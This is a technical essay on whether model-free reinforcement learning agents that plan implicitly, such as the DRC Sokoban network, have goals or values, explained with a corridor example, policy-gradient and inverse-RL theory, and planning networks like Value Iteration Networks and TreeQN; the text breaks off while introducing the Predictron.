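# Implicit planning in model-free reinforcement learning agents and whether it gives them goals

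## What are model-free agents, values, planning and goals?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings return a numerical reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Some agents have a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead before they act. Model-free agents have no such model, and many of them also choose actions without using an estimate of future reward. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) reported in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that a model-free network with no built-in planner behaved in many ways as if it had one, although researchers had long treated model-free agents as close to the opposite of planners. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans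 inside such a network while it played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

People commonly explain a purposeful act by its goal, a result that the actor expected and wanted. A network that plans, but chooses actions without using a component that judges results, does not fit this explanation well, though it does not look much like a bundle of reflexes either.

### A corridor with food at one end

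An agent is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with food on square 4. It starts on square 2 and can step left or right. If it steps left from square 1, it hits the wall and stays on square 1. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0.

The agent's situation at a given moment, here simply the square it occupies, is the **state**, and the step it takes is the **action**. The **return** is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ sets how much less:

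Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent on square 3 that steps right has a return of 1. An agent that goes straight to the food has a return of 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1.

A **policy** is the function that maps what the agent observes to probabilities of its actions. In the corridor, three numbers specify the policy, namely the probabilities of stepping right from squares 1, 2 and 3. In the agents discussed later, the policy is a neural network that maps observations to action probabilities in the same way.

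A **value function** is an estimate of expected return. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) gives the standard definitions of its two forms. V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both depend on the policy as well as the state. For an agent that always steps right, V of square 2 is 0.9. For an agent that flips a coin at every step, it is only about 0.52, because that agent wanders and reaches the food later. The coin-flipper's Q on square 2 is about 0.66 for right and 0.39 for left. The policy and the corridor determine these expected returns, whether or not any part of the agent estimates them.

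### Learning a policy from reward

The simplest way to train a policy directly is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays a whole episode with its current policy. The algorithm then goes back over the episode and, for each action, adds up the return that followed it. Finally it changes the policy so that each action becomes more probable in the state where the agent took it, and the push is stronger where the return was larger:

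Δθ = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers (a network's weights, or the three numbers of the corridor), and α is a small step size. πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇θ log πθ, is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest.

Suppose the coin-flipper steps left from square 2 to square 1, then right three times through squares 2 and 3 to the food. The returns following its four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All four steps get a push, including the wasteful first one. On square 2 the two pushes oppose each other, and the push towards right (0.9) is slightly stronger than the push towards left (0.729). A single episode is noisy, but over many episodes the average push follows the expected returns of 0.39 for left and 0.66 for right, and the policy drifts towards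 stepping right.

The formula needs the return rather than the immediate reward. If the algorithm used only the reward of the current step, it would make only the step from square 3 onto the food more likely, and the agent would keep choosing at random on squares 1 and 2. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) make the general point in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* and suggest that people overlook it because many behavioural experiments use tasks with a single repeated choice, like picking between slot machines, where expected reward and value are the same.

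Sampled returns vary a lot between episodes, which slows learning. Actor-critic training reduces this noise by learning a value estimate, the **critic**, alongside the policy, the actor. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning* describes this step as replacing the return along one trajectory with the expected return over all the trajectories that could follow. Guez and colleagues use the critic as a baseline, so they weight each action by Gₜ − V(sₜ), the amount by which the return was better or worse than expected, instead of by Gₜ. Suppose the critic has learned that the coin-flipper's expected return from square 2 is 0.52. A direct run to the food has a return of 0.9, so its first step gets a weight of 0.38. A ten-step ramble has a return of 0.39, so its first step gets a weight of −0.13 instead of 0.39. They also cut the return short after some number of steps and use the critic's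 estimate for the remainder.

### Four agents in the same corridor

Four kinds of agent could all learn to walk to the food, and an onlooker might not be able to tell them apart after training.

A policy-gradient agent with no critic, such as one trained with plain REINFORCE, ends up with three probabilities close to 1. On square 2 it steps right because the probability of stepping right is high. It stores nothing about how good a step is or what lies at the end of the corridor.

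An actor-critic agent has the same kind of policy and also a critic, but it does not use the critic's output to choose actions. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is of this type. Its recurrent layers produce a vector of activations at each step. One small output layer, the "policy head", turns that vector into a score for each action, and another, the "value head", turns it into an estimate of V. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest score. However, training the critic also shapes the layers that the two heads share, so the activations that the policy head receives probably contain information about expected return. Whether the policy head uses that information has to be tested by experiment.

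A Q-learner has no separate policy. It learns Q for each action in each state and takes the action with the largest Q. On square 2, Q is 0.9 for right and about 0.73 for left, so the agent goes right. The agent estimates values and uses them, but they are scores for actions. The 0.9 would be the same if the prize were water or a coin instead of food. The agent has no record that stepping right leads to square 3, or that square 4 holds anything.

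A model-based agent keeps the record that the other three agents lack. One part of its model predicts what each action leads to (moving right from square 2 leads to square 3), and another part assigns a worth to the results (food is worth 1). Before each step, the agent simulates possible routes and compares where they end. If someone changes the worth of food in its model from 1 to −1, its next step changes too. The other three agents would have to return to the food and be penalized for it, probably many times, before their stored numbers shifted.

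| Agent | What it keeps after training | What settles the next step | Where a value estimate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no critic | A policy | The policy | During training only, as a sampled return |
| Actor-critic | A policy and V | The policy | In the critic, which the choice ignores |
| Q-learner | Q for each action in each state | The largest Q | At every choice, as a score for an action |
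| Model-based | Predicted results of actions, and the worth of those results | A comparison of predicted results | At every choice, attached to outcomes |

The phrase "never explicitly estimates outcome values" best fits the agent without a critic. If "outcome values" means the worth of particular results, the phrase fits every agent except the model-based one, since even the Q-learner only scores actions. If it covers any value-like estimate, the Q-learner is excluded too, because it makes such estimates all the time. Under this reading, the actor-critic agent fits the description only in how it chooses actions.

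Fox and Loewenstein dispute even that claim. They write against a background in neuroscience, where critics have argued that the evidence for value signals in the brain is weaker than people had thought, and where several authors have proposed policy-gradient models of behaviour as a way to do without values altogether. Fox and Loewenstein reply that the values have only moved. The theorem from which REINFORCE derives has Q in it:

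∇θ J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇θ log πθ(a | s) ]

where J is the expected return that training tries to raise and E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. REINFORCE puts the sampled return in the place of Q, and a sampled return is by definition an estimate of Q, if a rough one. The agent therefore needs values to learn, though it does not need them to act. They call these values "volatile", because the algorithm uses them once and throws them away. They allow for variants of the method that never represent value directly, but even there, they add, a simple transformation would recover it. And they draw a moral about what the word "agent" covers: it should mean the whole algorithm, learning rule included, and not just the policy network.

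This seems right for an animal that keeps learning all its life, but it has less force for a network whose weights no longer change, like the one Bush and colleagues examined after training. The learning rule has stopped running and no returns come in, so whatever makes the agent step right is in its weights and activations. Fox and Loewenstein's argument still establishes that values helped to put it there.

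### Planning at the moment of choice

Planning has more than one meaning in reinforcement learning. In background planning, an agent uses a model during training to generate extra practice for its policy. Decision-time planning, the only kind at issue here, happens when the agent has to choose an action.

Bush and colleagues take plans to be sequences of potential future actions. To count as planning under their definition, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. An agent on square 2 would meet these conditions if it formed the plans "right, right" and "left, right, right, right", predicted that the first reaches the food in two steps and the second in four, and stepped right because of that comparison. An agent that formed both plans but moved by a separate reflex would fail the last condition.

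This is close to what neighbouring fields mean by planning. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. The neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel, whom Bush and colleagues cite, define it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required the agent to consult an explicit model of its world. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences somehow. Keeping it would have ruled out planning in model-free agents, which by definition have no explicit model.

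Engineers built planning into the program MuZero. It learns a model of its environment and applies Monte Carlo Tree Search, a hand-written procedure that tries out sequences of moves inside the model, returns more often to branches that have scored well, and chooses a move when the search ends. An engineer can identify the model, the tree and the numbers that rate its branches. Bush and colleagues compare MuZero with other systems according to how much their designers supplied. AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game instead of a learned model. Thinker has an explicit model but learns how to search. Designers supplied the least to the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced, which has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search procedure.

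If a DRC plans, it does so implicitly, by forming and changing routes within its activations. Nobody designated any part of the network for planning, so an observer cannot tell from the design whether it plans.

Explaining *why* an agent steps right requires a definition of planning that refers to what happens inside the agent, as the three conditions do. Guez and colleagues instead measured planning by its effects on behaviour, such as whether an agent solves more puzzles when it has extra time to think. They doubted that a deep network trained on examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be said not to plan merely because it contains no explicit look-ahead. In the corridor, however, an agent with three stored probabilities takes exactly the steps a planner would, so their behaviour can't distinguish them. Sokoban is a much better test because it has too many layouts to memorise,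 but an agent could still play it well by using clever rules of thumb.

The second condition is that an agent evaluates its plans, and Bush and colleagues accept behaviour such as avoiding bad plans or improving them as evidence of this. A network could do that much without anything resembling a value. For example, it might drop a route because a wall blocks it, without representing one open route as better than another. So an agent can qualify as a planner while it remains unclear whether it computes values at all.

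### Acting for a goal without a place for values

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes a widespread belief that purposeful behaviour relies on a model of the world with a descriptive side, about what is the case, and a prescriptive side, about what is desirable. Standard reinforcement learning uses a representation of states for the descriptive side and a separate reward function for the prescriptive side. (The paper itself explores the idea that both sides emerge together from the agent's goal.) On the common view, to act for a goal is to act because one expects a certain outcome and values it. The model-based agent in the corridor fits this view well, since it steps right because it predicts food and rates food highly.

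Some philosophers and machine learning writers draw a similar line. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search forward with a model can do something more, which may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A forum post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, compares the suggestion in its title with psychologists' usage, in which goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing what one's actions bring about and what the results are worth.

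The policy-gradient agent does badly by this standard. It steps right because a number for "right" is high, and nothing else in the agent's own workings explains the step.

One could object that the explanation should also include why the number is high, which is that stepping right led to food in the past. *Machine learning, functions and goals* builds on a fact of this sort. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of what a system does, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. The paper concludes that these systems are agents, while the products of supervised learning (training on examples with correct answers attached) are not. This is a serious reason to credit even the corridor walker with some sort of directedness towards food. But it applies equally to three stored probabilities and to a network that forms and revises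 routes, because it concerns how the policy came about, not what happens on square 2 when the agent moves.

The reward signal defines the goal of the learning problem, and the learning rule uses it to change the policy. Once the weights are fixed, the agent would walk to square 4 exactly as before even if an engineer switched the reward off. So saying that the agent's goal is its reward doesn't help much either.

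The Sokoban network makes this harder to dismiss as a minor point about corridors, because it forms plans and acts on them, and so seems to meet more of the common view's requirements than a stored habit does. Yet the part that chooses its actions has no component built or labelled to represent how good an outcome is. This leaves open whether such an agent computes values anyway, somewhere between its input and its choice of action, and whether doing so would be enough for it to have a goal. An answer to one question does not settle the other. A network might compute something like a value and still have no goal, if having a goal takes more than that, or it might have a goal without computing values, if goals are a matter of what a system reliably brings about.

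## Does a policy contain values that it never estimates?

The policy-gradient agent in the corridor discards every return it samples and keeps only three probabilities. But the returns determined whether each probability rose or fell, so the finished policy should contain some information about them. How much of it an observer can recover depends on the training method. Under one common method, the log-probabilities of a fully trained policy equal the action values, apart from a constant in each state. Under another, the policy's numbers keep growing even though the action values stay the same.

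### What each update writes into the policy

The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of change in θ that raises expected return fastest. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

∇θ J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇θ π(a | s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. The formula is the expectation from Fox and Loewenstein's argument, written as a sum. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula has no term for that effect, so the agent can estimate the gradient from its own experience.

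The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so any change that raises one must lower others by the same total. Adding the same number to the Q of every action in a state therefore doesn't change the gradient. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a learned approximation of Q has to get the relative value of the actions in each state right, but not their absolute value or how it varies from state to state. This relative value is called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

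The simplest policy to analyse keeps one adjustable score, or logit, for each action in each state. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For this policy the gradient formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) comes down to:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a)

On square 2 the coin-flipper's advantages are about +0.14 for right and −0.14 for left, so training raises the score for right and lowers the score for left. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe a more direct link for the natural policy gradient, a variant that allows for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. To a first approximation, each step adds an action's estimated advantage, times the step size, to its log-probability. The log-probabilities then work like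 a running total of advantages under all the policies the agent had during training, which generally differs from the advantage under the final policy.

### When log-probabilities are values

Engineers often give the agent a bonus reward for unpredictability so that it does not stop exploring too early. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a) log π(a), multiplied by a temperature τ. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

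With this bonus the best policy has an exact form. Take one state and treat its Q-values as fixed. The policy should make this quantity as large as possible:

F(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

Define V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ), and consider the policy π\*(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ). This choice of V makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = V + τ log π\*(a), and substituting that into F gives

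F(π) = V − τ Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π\*(a)]

The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So F is largest when π = π\*. The best policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), and

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Schulman and colleagues use this argument for a single choice and then extend it to sequences of choices, where Q and V also count the entropy bonuses still to come. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, connect neighbouring states. If action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, then

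V(s) − γ V(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)

The equation holds for every action, including bad ones. The paper also proves the converse, that any policy and value function satisfying the equation for all states and actions are optimal. It concludes that a separate critic is unnecessary because "the actor itself can serve as its own critic."

Suppose τ = 1 and a state has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these Q-values add up to 11.107, and V is the natural logarithm of that sum, 2.408.

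| Action | Q | exp(Q) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The log-probabilities are 1 apart, like the Q-values, so an observer who knows τ could work out from the action frequencies alone that A is worth 1 more than B, and B 1 more than C. Adding 10 to every Q-value raises V by 10 but leaves the probabilities at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the policy doesn't show whether the agent's options are all excellent or all mediocre. It doesn't show the scale of the Q-values either, since values of 20, 10 and 0 with τ = 10 produce the same policy. An observer who doesn't know τ can recover only the ratios between the gaps.

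In an actor-critic agent, the value head could supply the missing level. Schulman and colleagues built a Q-learner this way, keeping the network of an ordinary actor-critic agent and defining Q(s, a) as the value head's V(s) plus τ log π(a | s) from the policy head. In principle, then, an agent with these two heads has a Q-value for every action, even though it has no separate output for Q.

Real agents meet the conditions only roughly. Standard training code rewards unpredictability at the present step but leaves future entropy out of the return, a version that Schulman and colleagues call naive. A similar identity still holds at the point where the regularised gradient is zero. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) derives an estimate of Q from the policy at that point, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the matching formula for the advantage,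 τ(log π(a | s) + H(s)), where H is the entropy. In the example H is 0.832, so action A has an advantage of 0.425, which equals 2 minus the average Q of 1.575. But few large networks reach that point exactly in training. The temperatures are also very small. Schulman and colleagues used τ = 0.01 for Atari video games, and at that setting a gap of 0.1 in Q makes one action about 22,000 times as probable as the other. Most of the value information is then in the probabilities of actions that the agent almost never takes, and training rarely corrects those probabilities.

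### Gaps that keep growing

Without an entropy bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action. A softmax can do that only if the best action's score is infinitely higher than the others, so training approaches the optimal policy by sending the parameters to infinity, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* explains. *Accelerated Policy Gradient* (2023) proves that, where every state has a single best action, the gap between that action's score and the others grows without bound. Meanwhile, the agent's performance settles. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps.

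In a single choice between two actions, the gap between a policy's scores depends on training time as well as on the difference in value. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the actions are worth 1 and 0, the scores start equal, and training follows the exact gradient, the gap is about 5.2 at time 100, 7.6 at time 1,000 and 9.9 at time 10,000. If the better action were worth 2, the gap at time 100 would be about 6.0, which the original pair reaches at time 200. An observer who finds a gap of 6.0 therefore can't tell whether the actions differ more in value or the policy was trained for longer, although the policy still shows which action is better.

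### Many rewards behind one policy

Action values depend on rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer those rewards from the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL* that this set has a degenerate member, since a constant reward for all states explains any policy. If every square in the corridor gave a reward of 0, all walks would have the same total reward, so going straight to square 4 would be as good as any other walk.

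Less trivial alternatives come from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along any route, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so every route from that state gains or loses the same amount.

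In the corridor, let Φ be 5 on square 2 and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto square 2 from either neighbour now gives a reward of 4.5, and leaving it gives −5. The agent still walks to the food, though these rewards look like those of an agent strongly attached to square 2. From square 2, walking directly to the food has a return of −4.1, and stepping left first and then walking there has a return of −4.271, so the gap is the same 0.171 as before. Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless one knows something about the environment.

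Even when an agent stores explicit values, their level may not affect its behaviour. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ with one that gets no shaping rewards but starts from Q-values set by Φ. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

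An entropy bonus rules out the constant reward as an explanation of the corridor walker, because the bonus alone would never produce a near-certain walk to the food. It does not rule out shaping. Rearranging Nachum and colleagues' equation gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ V(s′)

Replacing V with any function of state gives a reward that makes π optimal, and any two such rewards differ only by a shaping term. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises all the rewards that lead to a given policy in this setting, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general state and action spaces.

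More evidence narrows the choice of reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, fixes the reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments aren't different enough if shaping the reward with some potential in one gives the same function as shaping it with some potential in the other. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) instead calibrates the unknown offset using an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and whose value is zero. This precision matters for prediction, since *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that an inferred reward carries over to new dynamics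 only if it is identified up to a constant.

All these results assume that the agent is optimal, or optimal apart from the entropy bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner" that turns rewards into a policy, and they let the planner be irrational in any way. The corridor walk then fits equally well with an agent that wants food and plans well, one that wants to avoid food but always takes the worst action for that goal, or one that wants nothing and has a planner that outputs "step right" whatever the reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because each pair can match the behaviour in all of them.

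Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest available, and that reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable. They consider only a human's policy, seen from outside. Researchers studying a neural network can also examine its internals, which gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann left out.

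### Rewards read from language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns a logit to every possible next token. Several recent papers apply the identities above to these logits.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) showed that the logits of a model trained only to predict the next token are the optimal Q-function for an inverse reinforcement learning problem. A reward, which they call endogenous, can be derived from these logits. The proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) reaches a related result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations. When γ = 1, training a model to copy the text is the same as finding the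 Q-function that best explains it, because the value terms cancel along the text, much as shaping terms do, leaving the ordinary likelihood of the demonstrated tokens.

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that a language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. Its proof defines the reward so that the logits satisfy the Bellman equation, the rule that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The same construction would work for a network with random weights, so the existence of a matching reward is no evidence that the network has learned one. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that pre-training "implicitly constructs a reward function" in the logits, which seems too strong. If the reward reflects anyone's values, it reflects those of the writers whose text the model imitates.

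The recovered reward also has an arbitrary part. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text doesn't change the model's probabilities or its score on next-token prediction, so training doesn't determine the constant. But the constant changes the recovered reward by a shaping term. *ShiQ* (2025) instead starts from a given reward and trains the logits to satisfy a Bellman equation, so training makes them Q-values.

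### A world model in the policy

A policy can also carry information about the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents far more versatile than the corridor walker. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and an environment, whereas this paper tries to infer the environment from a policy and its goals.

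Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state on the next step or at some later time, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions, where the rules never change and every state is reachable from every other. Under these conditions an algorithm can estimate each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, from the policy alone. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

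√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm works by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot takes instructions in a slippery corridor, where a step right from square 2 succeeds 70% of the time. An observer tells it to attempt that step 100 times and achieve either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes", with a different opening move for each goal. A competent robot opens with the move for "more than k" when k is small and switches to the other when k is near 70, so the observer can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches. For P = 0.7 and a flawless agent, the error bound is about 0.065 when n is 101 and about 0.0065 when n is 10,001.

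Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They also prove that the policy of an agent that optimises only the result of its next action gives no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, extends the theorem to randomised policies and some partially observed environments. It also shows that recovery fails if all states look the same, because the best policy then does not depend on the transition probabilities.

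The theorem does not cover the Sokoban network or the corridor walker, since neither takes varied goals as input. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy all their assumptions without predicting anything.

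### Recoverable, decodable and used values

A policy can therefore contain values in several senses. A value is **recoverable** if an observer can derive it from the policy's action probabilities, given assumptions about, for example, τ and how close the policy is to optimal. Maximum-entropy measures of goal-directedness rely on values in this sense. A value is **decodable** if a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can read it from them. A value is **used** if the network relies on it, as an estimate of how well things will go, to choose an action. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, in which they change the quantity inside the network and check whether its choices change as they would expect from a change in value.

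An observer can sometimes recover values from a policy that doesn't use them to choose actions. Suppose an engineer trains an agent with an entropy bonus until it is optimal, copies its action probabilities into a lookup table and deletes the agent. One row reads 0.665, 0.245, 0.090. A program then acts by finding the row for the current state and drawing an action with those probabilities. An observer who knows that τ = 1 can calculate from this row that successive Q-values differ by 1. But the program doesn't estimate or compare the results of actions, and it would run the same way if the engineer had filled the row with random probabilities.

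The program uses the probabilities in its table, and these count as values if a value is only a score that makes an action more or less likely. But every policy uses values in that sense, so calling them values is not very informative. The table has no entry for how good any result is, so if food became poisonous, the engineer would have to rewrite the rows one by one. If a network used the worth of food to choose actions, changing that one quantity would shift its choices in many states together.

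An agent does not necessarily use the values that a probe can decode from it. In an actor-critic agent, a probe will probably find information about expected return in the layers that the policy and value heads share, even if the policy head ignores it. Richens and colleagues also note that, because probes have to be trained, it can be unclear whether the information is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

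An agent can also use values that nobody could recover from its behaviour. The corridor's Q-learner compares 0.9 with 0.73 on square 2 and always steps right, so an observer could infer which value is larger but not by how much. Some of the Sokoban network's activations resemble values, and evidence that it uses them that way has to come from reading and changing those activations.

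## How can planning happen inside a policy network?

Several research groups built planning into neural networks before anyone reported that an ordinary network had learned it. They took a known planning procedure, rewrote its steps as network layers, and let training set the parameters. The designs range from networks whose layers carry out a textbook planning algorithm to the DRC, whose engineers fixed none of the procedure in advance.

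### A planner made of convolutions

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy for a task with known rules and rewards. It gives every state a provisional value, usually 0, and then improves the values in repeated sweeps:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in brackets is a provisional Q. Each sweep replaces a state's value with the Q of its best action, and after enough sweeps the values approach the returns of the best possible policy.

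Tamar and colleagues noticed that a network can perform a sweep over a grid with two ordinary layers. An agent on a grid can only move to a neighbouring square, so the sum needs only nearby values. A convolution computes sums of this kind. It slides a small window of weights over a map and, at each square, multiplies the entries under the window by the weights and adds up the results. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) writes the sweep out with separate weights for the reward map and the value map, in essence as follows:

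Qₐ(i) = Σδ [ wᴿₐ(δ) R(i + δ) + wⱽₐ(δ) V(i + δ) ]

V(i) ← maxₐ Qₐ(i)

Here i is a square, and δ runs over the positions in the window. The convolution turns the reward map R and the value map V into one Q map per action. The network then takes the largest Q across actions at each square to get a new value map, which it feeds back into the convolution with the same reward map. It repeats this step K times.

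Suppose the corridor has a fifth square with food in it, and entering that square earns 1 and ends the episode. The reward map is 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The window for "right" applies a weight of 1 to the reward map and 0.9 to the value map, both at the square to the right of i. The window for "left" applies the same weights at the square to the left. All values start at 0, and the value of square 5 stays at 0 because no reward follows it.

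| After sweep | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The first sweep changes only square 4, which is next to the food. Each later sweep carries the value one square further left and multiplies it by 0.9. After three sweeps the value of square 1 is still 0, and an agent there would have no reason to prefer right to left. Tamar and colleagues therefore chose K in proportion to the size of the grid. To act, the network selects the Q-values for the agent's square and passes them to a small final network that outputs action probabilities. On square 2, a fifth sweep gives Q-values of 0.81 for right and 0.66 for left.

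The network learns to produce its reward map from an image of the grid. Training adjusts the layers that produce the map and the convolution weights together, end to end, until the network's moves are good. In the main grid experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the network to copy the moves of an optimal policy, so it learned a "reward map" without ever receiving a reward. The labels "reward" and "value" describe what the designers meant the maps to hold, and Tamar and colleagues point out that the learned rewards need not be the true ones.

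In the corridor, the values can be far from correct without affecting the agent's behaviour. A convolution uses the same weights on every square, so square 5's value will not stay at 0 unless another part of the network marks that square as final. Repeated sweeps will then add the reward for stepping back to square 4 and collecting the food a second time, then a third, and so on. With enough sweeps, squares 1 to 4 settle at about 3.84, 4.26, 4.74 and 5.26. These values would be right if the agent could collect the food repeatedly, but it can't. They still rise from left to right, so the agent walks to the food as before, and training that checks only its moves won't correct them.

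Other errors in the value map do affect behaviour. In a navigation experiment from *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, agents with a value iteration network often stopped moving because they were in a local minimum of the value function.

### Fixing less of the procedure

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built their networks around a tree of predicted states. A learned function takes an encoding of the current state and predicts the next encoding for each action, then does the same for each prediction, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, the tree has 4 + 16 = 20 predicted states. Other learned functions assign a reward to each predicted step and a value to each predicted state. A fixed rule combines these rewards and values, working back up the tree, into a Q-value for each action available now. ATreeC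 converts the Q-values into action probabilities with a softmax, so the whole tree serves as a policy.

The designers fixed the tree and the rule for combining its numbers, but training determined what those numbers represented. Farquhar and colleagues found that the scores sometimes made intuitive sense, with better sequences of actions scoring above worse ones, but the agents often did not follow the highest-scoring branches. An agent that replans at every step will sometimes switch plans, but a frequent mismatch suggests that the scores were not simply ratings of plans. Adding a training term that pulled the predicted rewards towards the real ones improved performance, while a similar term for the predicted states did not. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agents could use the tree's computation in any way that improved their Q estimates, whether or not a person could interpret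 the tree as a plan.

The network in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) also has the structure of a search tree. Guez and colleagues report that it solved 84% of Sokoban levels after learning to imitate an expert.

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, used a single chain of internal states instead of a tree. At each internal step k the network outputs a reward rᵏ, a discount γᵏ and a value vᵏ, and it combines them much as a return combines real rewards:

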